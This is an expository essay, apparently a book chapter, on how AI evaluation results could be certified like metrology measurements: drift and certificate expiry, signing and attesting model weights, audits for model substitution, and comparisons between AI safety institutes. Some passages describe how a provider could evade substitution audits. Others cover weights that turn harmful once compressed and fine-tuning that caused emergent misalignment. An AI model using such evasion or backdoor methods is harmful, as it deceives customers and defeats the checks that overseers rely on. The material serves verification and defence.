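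None of these faults was in the weights. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip and says it holds them to strict equivalence standards. But each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Repeating M's test might not have revealed a fault of this size. If faulty servers produced 16% of M's answers, accuracy on those answers would have to drop from 84% to about 55% before M's average fell below 0.794, the lower end of its interval. A tester can detect a smaller drop by running the same questions before and after a change. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places.

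Operators also change prompts and tools on purpose. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had language models label business texts and found that choices such as the wording of the prompt or the model could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The range includes changes of model, so it doesn't show how much a new system prompt alone would matter, but even a 12-point shift would take M far outside its interval. A search tool can change the answers even if the operator does nothing, because the web pages it finds change.

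#### Users and the world

Hospitals have used fixed prediction models long enough for researchers to see what happens when patients and medical practice change. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their stated probabilities became less accurate. Both the frequency of the injury and its relationship to the models' input data had changed. Another study, of 1.83 million Maryland hospital discharge records, found that models for predicting deaths in hospital could remain effective for more than a year but gradually got worse.

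Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. In a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of the flagged patients have it. In one where 20% of patients have sepsis, 67% of the flagged patients do. The model's error rates are the same in both hospitals, but a doctor should interpret its warning differently in each.

A language model's answers can also become wrong without changing. If doctors revise a treatment guideline, a model that still repeats the old one is now wrong. Its score on the old answer key remains correct but no longer shows how useful the model is.

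The reference evaluation may change too, as its maintainers correct the answer key or replace leaked questions. A leak can raise the scores of newer models, making a checkpoint whose weights were already fixed look worse by comparison. The leak can raise the older checkpoint's own score only if the model has a search tool that finds the leaked answers.

#### Better elicitation

Old weights can also score higher when somebody finds a better way to use them. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13% to 95% with Zeng and colleagues' harness, although they reran the games with weaker results.

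Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed earlier gains of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They compared prompting methods, tools and other techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, though these figures describe the models and tests of that time. Some techniques involved extra training, which makes a new checkpoint, but others needed only better prompts or software.

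A better harness can falsify a certificate that sets an upper limit, such as "M cannot complete more than 5% of these hacking tasks", but a certificate that reports M's score in one harness stays correct. Anyone can publish a better harness without having any contact with M's developer. More people have a chance to find one as time passes, so an upper limit deserves less confidence as it gets older.

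### A formula for the expiry date

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, offers a formula for how long a verification lasts:

t = δ / λ,

where δ is the tolerated error and λ is the drift rate. Wang applies it to calibration in the machine-learning sense, so the drifting quantity is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the medical example, the tolerated error is 0.02 and the drift rate is 0.01 a month, so the verification lasts two months. In financial trading, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a drift of 0.1 a week, it lasts only 17 hours.

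The idea is familiar in metrology. JCGM's *stability of a measuring instrument* gives the time a property takes to change by a stated amount as one way to quantify stability. Wang calls this time a "half-life", which is a little misleading because the drift could have used up all of the tolerance by then, rather than half.

In Wang's derivation, λ is an upper limit on the drift, so the formula gives the time during which the drift is sure to stay within the tolerance. The error may still be acceptable much later. But the formula does not account for uncertainty in the first measurement. If that uncertainty takes up 0.01 of the 0.02 tolerance, only 0.01 remains for drift, and the certificate is valid for one month instead of two.

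Frequent verification also needs a lot of data. Wang estimates that one verification takes about Lε / δ³ cases with known answers, where ε is the model's error rate, δ is the tolerance, and L limits how abruptly the gap can vary with the stated confidence. With ε = 0.05, L = 1 and δ = 0.02, that is 6,250 cases every two months, or about 3,100 a month. Halving the tolerance to 0.01 would require 50,000 cases every month, because each verification needs eight times as many cases and lasts half as long.

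The drift rates in these examples are assumptions. Anyone certifying a medical model should find out how fast its error changes in the hospital where it is used before putting "two months" on the model's certificate.

### When drift is not steady

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use*, tests on a small scale the assumption that errors grow steadily. The data cover 40 million views of online advertisements over ten days in October 2014. Liu trained three kinds of model on five days of data to predict whether a user would click, then tested them on each of the next four days.

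For the simplest model, the average gap between predicted and observed click rates was 0.0091 on the first test day and 0.0116 on the second. It then fell to 0.0082 on the third day and 0.0057 on the fourth, so the model was more accurate at the end than at the beginning. A straight line through the first two points would have given 0.0166 on the fourth day. When Liu moved the training period by one day, the errors varied differently from day to day but just as irregularly.

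Four days is too short to show slow changes like those in the kidney study, and predicting clicks is a much narrower task than answering questions. Steady drift might describe a patient population fairly well over several years, but it describes day-to-day changes in web traffic poorly, and a server fault that starts within minutes even worse.

Suppose M's provider makes a change that increases M's error by 0.06 about once every six months, at unpredictable times. The average drift is then 0.01 a month, as in Wang's medical example, and with a tolerance of 0.02 the formula again gives two months. But the chance that no such change has happened after t months is e^(−t/6), so the certificate has a 28% chance of being out of date after two months and a 37% chance of still being good after six. No fixed interval works well here, because we can't predict the next jump from the average rate.

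### Dates and events

Many of these jumps come from decisions that somebody knows about. An operator who installs new server software can test the system that day instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. The amount of testing needed depends on what changed.

| Event | What is now in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New server software, chips or numerical format | Whether the deployed system still performs as tested | The same questions, before and after the change |
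| New system prompt, tool or data source | Results for every task it affects | Tests of those tasks in the new set-up |
| New users or a new purpose | Whether the test questions resemble real use | A test on a fresh sample of real tasks |
| Better elicitation method | Upper limits on what the model can do | Tests of dangerous abilities, using the new method |
| Corrected answer key | The score and any ranking | Scoring of the stored answers, without running the model again |
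| Further training | Every result | The whole certification, for a new checkpoint |

Event triggers fail when nobody notices the event. The compiler error at Anthropic was present before it caused any trouble. Operators also can't know about every new elicitation method, and a product's users may change gradually without any event to record.

Calendar dates provide some protection against such oversights, but widely spaced tests easily miss short faults. The corruption of Sonnet 4's answers lasted about nine days. A test every 90 days, the interval in Sokolov and colleagues' certificate, would have had about a 10% chance of falling within that period. If a fault persisted, the next test would come an average of 45 days after it began.

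Daily checks would reduce that delay to about half a day. An operator could send the deployed system a fixed set of questions each morning and order a full test if the score fell below a preset limit. This is the "black box" method of ILAC and OIML, and it has the same weakness here, since a check of short questions would miss a fault that affects only long documents. Daily checks would also cause false alarms. If ordinary variation crosses the limit on 1% of days, the operator should expect three or four unnecessary investigations a year.

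It is probably best for M's certificate to list the events that end its validity, describe the daily check and set a latest date for a full review. The interval before that review should depend on past results. If several reviews find nothing that the daily checks missed, the operator can reasonably lengthen the interval. The operator should not do this for upper limits on dangerous abilities, because the main risk there comes from other people's discoveries.

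### Adjustment and retraining

When a review finds that performance has slipped, the operator will want to correct it. In metrology, an instrument must usually be recalibrated after such an adjustment.

Machine-learning engineers sometimes skip this step. They often adjust a model's predicted probabilities by fitting a formula to recent data, which they call "recalibration". Liu tested the effect of recalibrating on a schedule, using the most recent six hours of data each time. The test covered 48 cases, combining two correction methods, three models, two training periods and four test days.

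The correction made the error larger in 16 of the 48 cases. When Liu retrained the models from different random starting points, the number was 14 in one repeat and 17 in another. In the worst case, the simplest model's error more than doubled, from 0.0054 to 0.0112. That model had predicted too few clicks the previous evening, so the correction raised its predictions. But the next day it would have predicted slightly too many clicks even without the correction, so raising its predictions increased the error.

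Six hours of data caused harm in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, and twelve hours in 3 to 5. These counts leave out the first test day, for which a longer period of data would have changed the test itself. The improvement came mainly from covering a longer period rather than from having more data, since a sample of 5% of the views, spread over the twelve hours, achieved 88% of it. But a longer period was not always better, as 24 hours of data caused harm in 9 to 11 cases.

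Liu also tried measuring the model's recent error first and making the correction only if that error was large. This did no better than always applying the same correction, because recent error only weakly predicted the next day's error. The corrections changed profit in a simulated auction by less than 0.3% in either direction. Still, a third of the adjustments would have made the product worse while giving it a more recent date. An operator can detect this only by measuring again after the adjustment, on data not used to make it.

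Retraining produces a new checkpoint, which may have lost abilities that nobody meant to change. Guan and colleagues warn that medical models updated with new data can lose what they learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Testing only the skill the developer wanted to improve would miss such a loss.

### How the law treats changes

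Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification." The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it happens after the system has gone on the market, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

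The EU AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes to a system that continues to learn in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

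This definition covers only changes to the system itself. It does not cover a change in the patient population or a third party's discovery of a better harness, even though the old test results may no longer be reliable in either case. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, which may reveal such problems.

The law also defines a "model" more broadly than a certificate can. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a developer's later training of a general-purpose model as part of the same model's life cycle. This makes sense for deciding who is responsible for the model. But one legal model may then include dozens of checkpoints, and somebody who has tested only one of them knows little about how the others would score.

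In the United States, medical device makers can get permission for some changes in advance. They submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that describes the planned changes, how they will develop and test each change, and the likely benefits and risks of each. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. Congress created this option in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

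Such a plan resembles a decision rule that the parties agree on before the measurement. A hospital software company might get permission to retrain a sepsis model every year, as long as the new version still detects at least 80% of cases on fresh data and does no worse for any major group of patients. If a version fails, the company keeps the old one. Permission to sell carries over to each version that passes, but the measured values do not, so every new version needs its own test results.

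## Showing that the deployed model is the one tested

Test results for a new version of a sepsis model help a hospital only if the hospital is running that version. The owner of a thermometer can compare the serial number on the certificate with the one on the case. An object's chain of custody is the record that connects the object in use with the one tested and shows who handled it in between. A checkpoint has no case to carry a serial number, and anyone who holds it can copy it. Most customers use it only through a provider's service and see only its answers.

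### Approving a type and verifying each instrument

Legal metrology deals with instruments whose readings have legal consequences, such as petrol pumps and electricity meters. Its authorities have always had to consider that a seller might alter an instrument after inspection. Much of a modern instrument is software, and OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) sets out how to control it. Europe's legal metrology authorities offer advice on the same subject in WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026).

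In a type evaluation, an authority examines one or a few specimens of a design and issues a certificate for it. In a verification, an inspector checks an individual instrument and marks it as fit for use. (The VIM defines "verification" more broadly.) To check the software, the inspector confirms that the instrument runs an approved version, that its configuration is compatible with the certificate, and that nobody has tampered with its settings.

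Scales need both checks because load cells differ slightly and each scale needs its own adjustment. OIML calls the settings for this adjustment device-specific parameters. Type-specific parameters are the same in every specimen, so the authority fixes them once, at type evaluation.

Copies of a checkpoint are identical. If a provider copies the hypothetical checkpoint M to 5,000 machines, repeating the full test on each one would be a waste, so type evaluation suits the weights. The software and settings around the weights can vary from machine to machine, as Anthropic's server faults showed, so they need individual verification, which can be brief. An inspector could confirm that every machine has the certified weights, compare the settings with the certificate, and run a short set of questions on each kind of server.

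Between inspections, the authorities rely on seals. A seal doesn't have to prevent a change if it makes the change evident. One of OIML's examples is a counter that nobody can reset and that goes up by one whenever somebody changes a protected setting. Its starting value is on the case, and a different value later counts as a broken seal. An operator could protect M's system prompt and sampling settings in the same way.

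OIML also requires a new software identification after any modification. A version number is enough at normal risk, but for raised risk OIML gives the example of a checksum that the instrument calculates from its own program, which is harder to fake than a version number. WELMEC lists using one identifier for different versions as a form of attack. By that standard, a product name is not an adequate identifier for a checkpoint, since OpenAI served different versions of GPT-4 under one name in 2023.

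OIML's examples include an instrument with a neural network whose weights change from time to time. After every change, the instrument calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, over all the weights in a fixed order and logs it. The matching weights stay in the instrument, or in external storage if space is short, for as long as national law requires and are available on request.

### From a file to an issuer

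A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the digest's bits. Finding two different files with the same digest by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

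For M, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The tester calculates the digest of M's weights and loads that same file into the harness.
2. The tester writes the digest on the certificate, where a thermometer's certificate has the serial number.
3. An operator who receives a copy of M calculates the digest again. If the two match, the operator has the file that the tester used.

The digest doesn't show who issued the certificate. To show that, the issuer needs a digital signature, which depends on a private key that the issuer keeps secret and a matching public key that it publishes. Software uses the private key and the digest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. A forger without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes this check.

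A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore uses a single signature to cover a list of all the files and their digests. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. To check a copy, the software verifies the signature, recalculates every digest and compares the results with the list.

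The user still has to check who signed the model, according to the documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Anyone can tamper with a model and sign the result with their own key. OpenSSF accepts several kinds of key, including certificates that signers issue to themselves, so a valid signature supports trust in the model only as far as the user has reason to trust the signer.

A developer's signature shows where the weights came from and that nobody has changed them since, but not how well they score. To issue a certificate, the testing laboratory would have to sign its own statement containing both the digest and the result. The signing library's format can hold such statements, and its maintainers hope to add descriptions of the model later. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, has a similar goal, given in its subtitle as "tamper-proof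 ML metadata records".

### What the hardware can report

A matching digest shows that the right file is on the disk, but the provider could keep M there for inspectors and answer customers with a cheaper model. Ruling this out requires checking what the machine has loaded, which some processors can report from a protected area called a trusted execution environment.

When a program starts in the protected area, the processor calculates the program's digest. A checker sends the machine a random number so that the machine cannot reuse an old report. The processor puts the number and the digest into a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the digest with the expected one.

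Normally the report covers only the program, because the weights load afterwards. The program therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them and add their digest to the report. The checker can rely on the weights' digest only if someone has inspected the program's code and found that it does this correctly.

OIML describes a software version of this exchange, in which an instrument calculates a checksum of its code together with the random number. But without protected hardware, a machine running altered code could keep a copy of the original just for this calculation.

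A customer also needs to know that an answer came from the machine that produced the report. If the protected program holds a signing key that never leaves the protected area, it can sign every answer. An Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describes such signed receipts for two types of hardware, AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX. Each receipt covers one answer, so an agent that calls a model fifty times would need fifty receipts. Another IETF draft (2026) would standardise how a machine reports the integrity of a model's weights. Both drafts are works in progress.

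A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. But Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that such proofs carry a substantial overhead for large models. They consider protected hardware more promising, provided that companies adopt it.

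### A proposed chain from training data to answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes joining these techniques into one chain of signed records. Each record contains the digest of the one before it, so altering an earlier record breaks the link.

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Training data | One digest that covers every document |
| Weights | Their digest and the number of layers |
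| Compressed copy, if any | Digests of the original and the copy, and the rounding error in each layer |
| Deployment | Digest of the weights in use, the hardware's report and a public key |
| Answer | Digests of the prompt, the answer and the weights, with the time |

For very large models, Sharif would hash each layer separately and combine the digests in pairs until one is left, an arrangement called a Merkle tree. If two copies differ, an engineer can then find which layer differs.

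The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft dated 31 March 2026. It expired on 2 October, and the IETF allows people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". According to Sharif, no production system signed individual answers this way when the draft came out.

The draft has gaps that matter for a certificate. Its procedure for checking the whole chain covers the signatures and digests but omits the hardware's report. Without that report, the chain depends on the provider's honesty, because a provider running a cheaper model could write M's digest into the records and sign them. The deployment record also has no fields for the system prompt, sampling settings, tools or filters, and no record in the chain contains a test result.

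*Provenance information in metrological traceability* (White, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes metrological traceability from provenance, the history of an object, including who changed it and how. Sharif's chain records only provenance, so even an unbroken chain could lead from an answer back to a checkpoint that nobody had tested.

### Checking from outside

A customer who distrusts the provider and has no signed receipts can only use the answers to check which model is running. Cai and colleagues list several reasons a provider might not serve the advertised model. It may use a smaller model or a compressed copy to save money, or send requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded.

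Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much. In tests, models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's Llama, they usually identified themselves as Llama.

#### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a statistical test, which Cai and colleagues later examined. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the weights, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, or piece of text. If P stands for the service and Q for the trusted copy, the statistic is

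MMD² = (average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q).

Suppose two answers from the service match in 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the trusted copy, but an answer from the service matches one from the trusted copy in only 10. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4, and it should be close to 0 for identical models. To see whether 4 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and checks how often they give a value of at least 4.

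In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models. For 11 of them, the answers differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. A different numerical format or a software fault could cause such a difference, so the result doesn't establish fraud.

The test is poor at detecting mild compression. Cai and colleagues tried to detect copies whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, the test's chance of detecting a real difference stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, its false-alarm rate. A provider can also evade detection by using the cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the real model.

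#### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers also differ from one another because they choose different temperatures, add system prompts or discourage repetition, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to ignore such choices and still detect a provider that substitutes another model in a small share of its answers.

The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the service:

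z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's distribution for that token. The settings an honest provider might use tend to shift z for all the answers together, so the auditor first picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero. If the provider has substituted another model, individual answers remain surprising after this adjustment, and the auditor counts those with z above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 configurations an honest provider might use and chooses a count that each would exceed at most 5% of the time.

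The researchers tried this on 26 services that they had classed as honest, with 200 requests per audit. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated cheating by mixing answers from other models into those of the advertised one. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B when another model wrote 10% of the answers.

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
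|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

A model from another developer is easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model is not. With default settings, the audit detected Qwen3.6-27B 69% of the time when one company served it and never when another did, so passing the audit doesn't rule out substitution.

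Repeating a weak audit raises the chance of both detection and false alarms. Six independent audits with a 33% detection rate would have about a 91% chance of catching the cheating provider at least once. But with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the highest for any honest service in that setting, they would also have about a 19% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once.

Two older tests did much worse under the same conditions. The researchers adapted one from Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The second test ranks each answer from the service among answers from the trusted copy. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely. With thresholds set to tolerate all the honest configurations, neither test ever detected a 10% substitution in the main comparisons.

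A certificate would remove much of this difficulty. The auditor has to tolerate many configurations because providers don't document theirs. If M's certificate fixed the temperature, the system prompt and the numerical format, any other configuration would violate it, and the auditor could set a stricter threshold. *API-TAIL* treats serving an 8-bit copy as honest, which is sensible when a provider has promised only a model's name, but would be wrong if the certificate specified 16 bits.

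An audit of this kind costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, but the auditor needs the weights, and many leading developers don't publish theirs. For closed models, a certifier could store a large sample of answers on the day of the test and later use Gao and colleagues' method to compare them with new answers. That would show whether the service had changed, but not why.

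#### Moonshot's comparison of hosts

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes their weights, and other companies sell access to them. Moonshot's vendor verifier sends the same requests to those companies and to its own service. It focuses on tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other programs, because a badly configured server can easily break them. It measures the share of tool calls that have the required format and how closely a host's model matches Moonshot's in which requests lead to a tool call.

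In a hypothetical example, Moonshot's service calls a tool on 500 of 2,000 requests, another host's service calls one on 480, and both call one on 440 of the same requests. The F1 score, the usual measure of overlap, is 2 × 440 / (500 + 480) = 0.90. This score means little without running Moonshot's service twice on the same requests and comparing the two runs. If they also score 0.90, the other host matches Moonshot's service as closely as anyone could expect.

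This test checks behaviour, so it can reveal a faulty server even when the weights are exactly right. But it compares hosts against a running service that Moonshot may change, unlike a fixed file of weights. A host could also pass with a compressed copy of the model that calls tools correctly but does worse at something else.

### The same model, a different result

A model's behaviour can change when its file has not, and vice versa. Compressing a model to fewer bits always produces a different file, but may barely affect its ordinary answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 examples of each version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same method had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

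That is reassuring about the style of everyday answers, but not about every task. Suppose a compressed copy of M gets 25 questions wrong that M got right, and 15 right that M got wrong. Its score falls only from 0.840 to 0.830, well inside M's interval, but 40 of the 1,000 results have changed. If most of the 25 new mistakes concern drug doses, a hospital would care far more about them than about the average score.

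An attacker can also exploit the rounding by choosing weights that behave well at full precision but become harmful when compressed. A tester who examines only the full-precision copy would certify it in good faith. Sharif cites research from 2025 in which such attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time. Sharif proposes limiting the rounding error in each layer, but this may not be enough, because such an attack can work with normal-sized errors. Testing the compressed copy itself is safer.

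Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the original model never gave harmful or hostile answers, but the fine-tuned model did about 20% of the time, which a test of coding skill alone would have missed.

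A new system prompt or tool can matter as much without changing the digest of the weights. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, gained 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness. An operator can therefore prove that M is running and still be offering a service that nobody has tested.

Comparing file digests can also cause false alarms. If an engineer moves M's weights into another file format, or splits one large file into ten, every file digest changes even though the weights haven't. Hashing the weights themselves in a fixed order, as both OIML and Sharif suggest, avoids this. The certificate must then specify that order and the numerical format, because the same number is stored as different bytes in 16 and 32 bits.

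### Which changes void a certificate

A change should void a certificate if it alters anything that the measurand includes. Which changes void it therefore depends on whether the certificate covers the checkpoint in a stated harness or the whole deployed system.

| Change | File digest | Certificate for the checkpoint | Certificate for the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers in a new file format | Changes | Stands if the digest of the numbers matches | Stands after a short check |
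| Copy on another server of a tested kind | Stays the same | Stands | Stands after a short check |
| Compression to fewer bits | Changes | Does not cover the compressed copy | Void until somebody tests the copy |
| Fine-tuning | Changes | Does not cover the new checkpoint | Void |
| New system prompt, tool, filter or sampling setting | Stays the same | Stands | Void for every task that the change could affect |

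Legal metrology has separate procedures for what OIML calls verified and traced updates. In a verified update, installing the new software breaks a seal, and the owner should not use the instrument for legal purposes until somebody has verified it again. A traced update needs no new verification, but it must not change the existing parameters. The instrument checks the new software's origin and integrity, installs it, and logs the time and the old and new versions. Repackaging M's weights could count as a traced update, but compression, fine-tuning and new prompts should count as verified updates.

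Providers may find this too slow if they switch formats often, for instance by serving an 8-bit copy at busy times and the 16-bit original at night. OIML allows one certificate to list several approved versions. A provider could have both copies tested in advance, with a separate score and digest for each, and log when each one was running.

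## Who could issue a certificate, and how laboratories are checked

A customer who knows which copy of M is running can look up its certified score, but that score is only as reliable as the laboratory that measured it. In metrology, accreditation bodies inspect laboratories, and laboratories compare their results with one another's, so customers don't have to judge a laboratory themselves.

### How metrologists check one another

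Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its methods are valid, its results are traceable with justified uncertainties, and its customers have no influence over what it reports. Assessors examine its records, watch its staff at work, and return periodically.

The accreditation covers a specific list of measurements, usually with the smallest uncertainty the laboratory may claim for each. An AI laboratory's list might include "share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions in English, with U of at least 0.03". That entry would not show that the laboratory can test whether a model helps people make weapons.

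Because a laboratory can keep excellent records and still get wrong answers, ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to compare their results with other laboratories' results where suitable comparisons exist. An organiser sends the same object, such as a thermometer, to each laboratory in turn. Each laboratory measures it without knowing the others' results, and the organiser compares each result with a reference value.

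National metrology institutes are at the top of the traceability chain, so nobody above them can provide that value. They check one another under the Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM MRA), which their directors signed in 1999. Each institute takes part in comparisons, and foreign colleagues review its quality system and claimed uncertainties. It can then list its approved measurements in a public database at the BIPM, which also publishes the comparison results under the institutes' names. The signatories recognise one another's certificates for the listed measurements, so a thermometer calibrated by Korea's institute doesn't need a second calibration in Germany. Accreditation bodies set up a parallel arrangement for ordinary laboratories through ILAC.

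### Scoring a laboratory

Organisers commonly score a laboratory's result with the formula

E_n = (laboratory value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²),

where U_lab and U_ref are the expanded uncertainties of the two values. The result is satisfactory if the size of E_n is at most 1, because the two uncertainties together are then large enough to explain the gap.

The formula works for the laboratory that scored the reference checkpoint at 0.605 when others had agreed on 0.620. Suppose its grader and harness have the same standard uncertainties as in M's budget, 0.010 and 0.012. Then U_lab is 2 × √(0.010² + 0.012²) = 0.031. If the agreed score has U_ref = 0.012,

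E_n = (0.605 − 0.620) / √(0.031² + 0.012²) = −0.015 / 0.0332 = −0.45,

which is satisfactory.

This calculation leaves out the choice of questions, the largest item in M's uncertainty budget, because all the laboratories ran the same 1,000 questions and an unusually hard set would lower all their scores together. It also treats variation between runs as negligible, which is reasonable if every laboratory averages many runs. Including the choice of questions would make the test too lenient. If it added an expanded uncertainty of 0.031 on each side, a laboratory that was 0.040 out would get an E_n of 0.73 and pass, when the correct figure is 1.20.

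A satisfactory E_n doesn't show that the harness is free of faults. The laboratory may still be losing 15 answers to a comma rule, but its stated uncertainty is wide enough to cover the loss. A laboratory can also pass by stating a large uncertainty. With U_lab = 0.10, it could be off by 0.10 and still pass, while a laboratory that claimed U_lab = 0.005 would fail with this example's gap of 0.015. Customers therefore need to see U_lab as well as E_n.

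In some ways a checkpoint is easier to use in a comparison between laboratories than a thermometer. It can't be damaged in transit, every laboratory can test its copy at the same time, and a digest confirms that the copies match. But if the agreed score is public, a laboratory could adjust its harness until it got that score. The organiser would need to use new questions and keep the reference value secret until every laboratory had reported.

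### The joint testing exercises

Government AI institutes have come closest to such a comparison. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they used GSM8K, the question-answering test SQuAD2.0, and MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, but they wanted to learn how to test together rather than to produce new results. They learned that minor differences in method can affect the scores, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

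Singapore, Japan and the UK led another exercise on whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented it in Paris in February 2025.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise on AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes marked the results in their own languages, so this part compared graders rather than laboratories. In 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the AI grader, people disagreed with the grader about whether the agent had passed.

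In the part on hacking skills, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models with a common baseline, and then each changed different settings. Seah and colleagues found that the instructions for one shared task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake made 4 of 10 attempts fail. Comparing laboratories can't reveal an error like this, because every laboratory that used those instructions would have had the same problem, and their scores could agree while all being too low.

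#### Singapore and Korea

The closest case to a real laboratory comparison is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Singapore and Korean institutes. It gave three models 12 office and customer-service tasks involving sensitive data, such as welcoming a new employee without passing on a colleague's passwords. Each institute wrote six of the tasks and ran all 12, ten times per model. They used the same AI grader and criteria but built their test software separately. The figures below are the shares of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

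| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The institutes agree closely except on Model B in Singapore's scenarios. They gave no uncertainties for these scores, but the simple formula for 60 runs gives U of about 0.127 for Singapore's 58.3% and 0.123 for Korea's 35.0%. With Singapore's result in place of the reference value,

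E_n = (0.350 − 0.583) / √(0.123² + 0.127²) = −1.32.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. For the other five pairs, the size of E_n is below 0.3.

The gap came from correctness rather than safety, since Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's. The cause is less clear. Singapore used imitation or local versions of the tools, while Korea connected some of them to live services. An AI model played the user in both set-ups, but in Singapore it talked to the agent directly, while in Korea the agent had to call it as a tool. Baek and colleagues deliberately left such differences in place, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

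The grader might also have contributed. A run counted only if it met all of about ten criteria, so a grader that wrongly failed 3% of criteria at random would reject about a quarter of perfect runs. Human reviewers disagreed with the grader on 2 of 61 criteria for Model B in Korea's runs of these scenarios, but that sample is too small to show whether the grader contributed.

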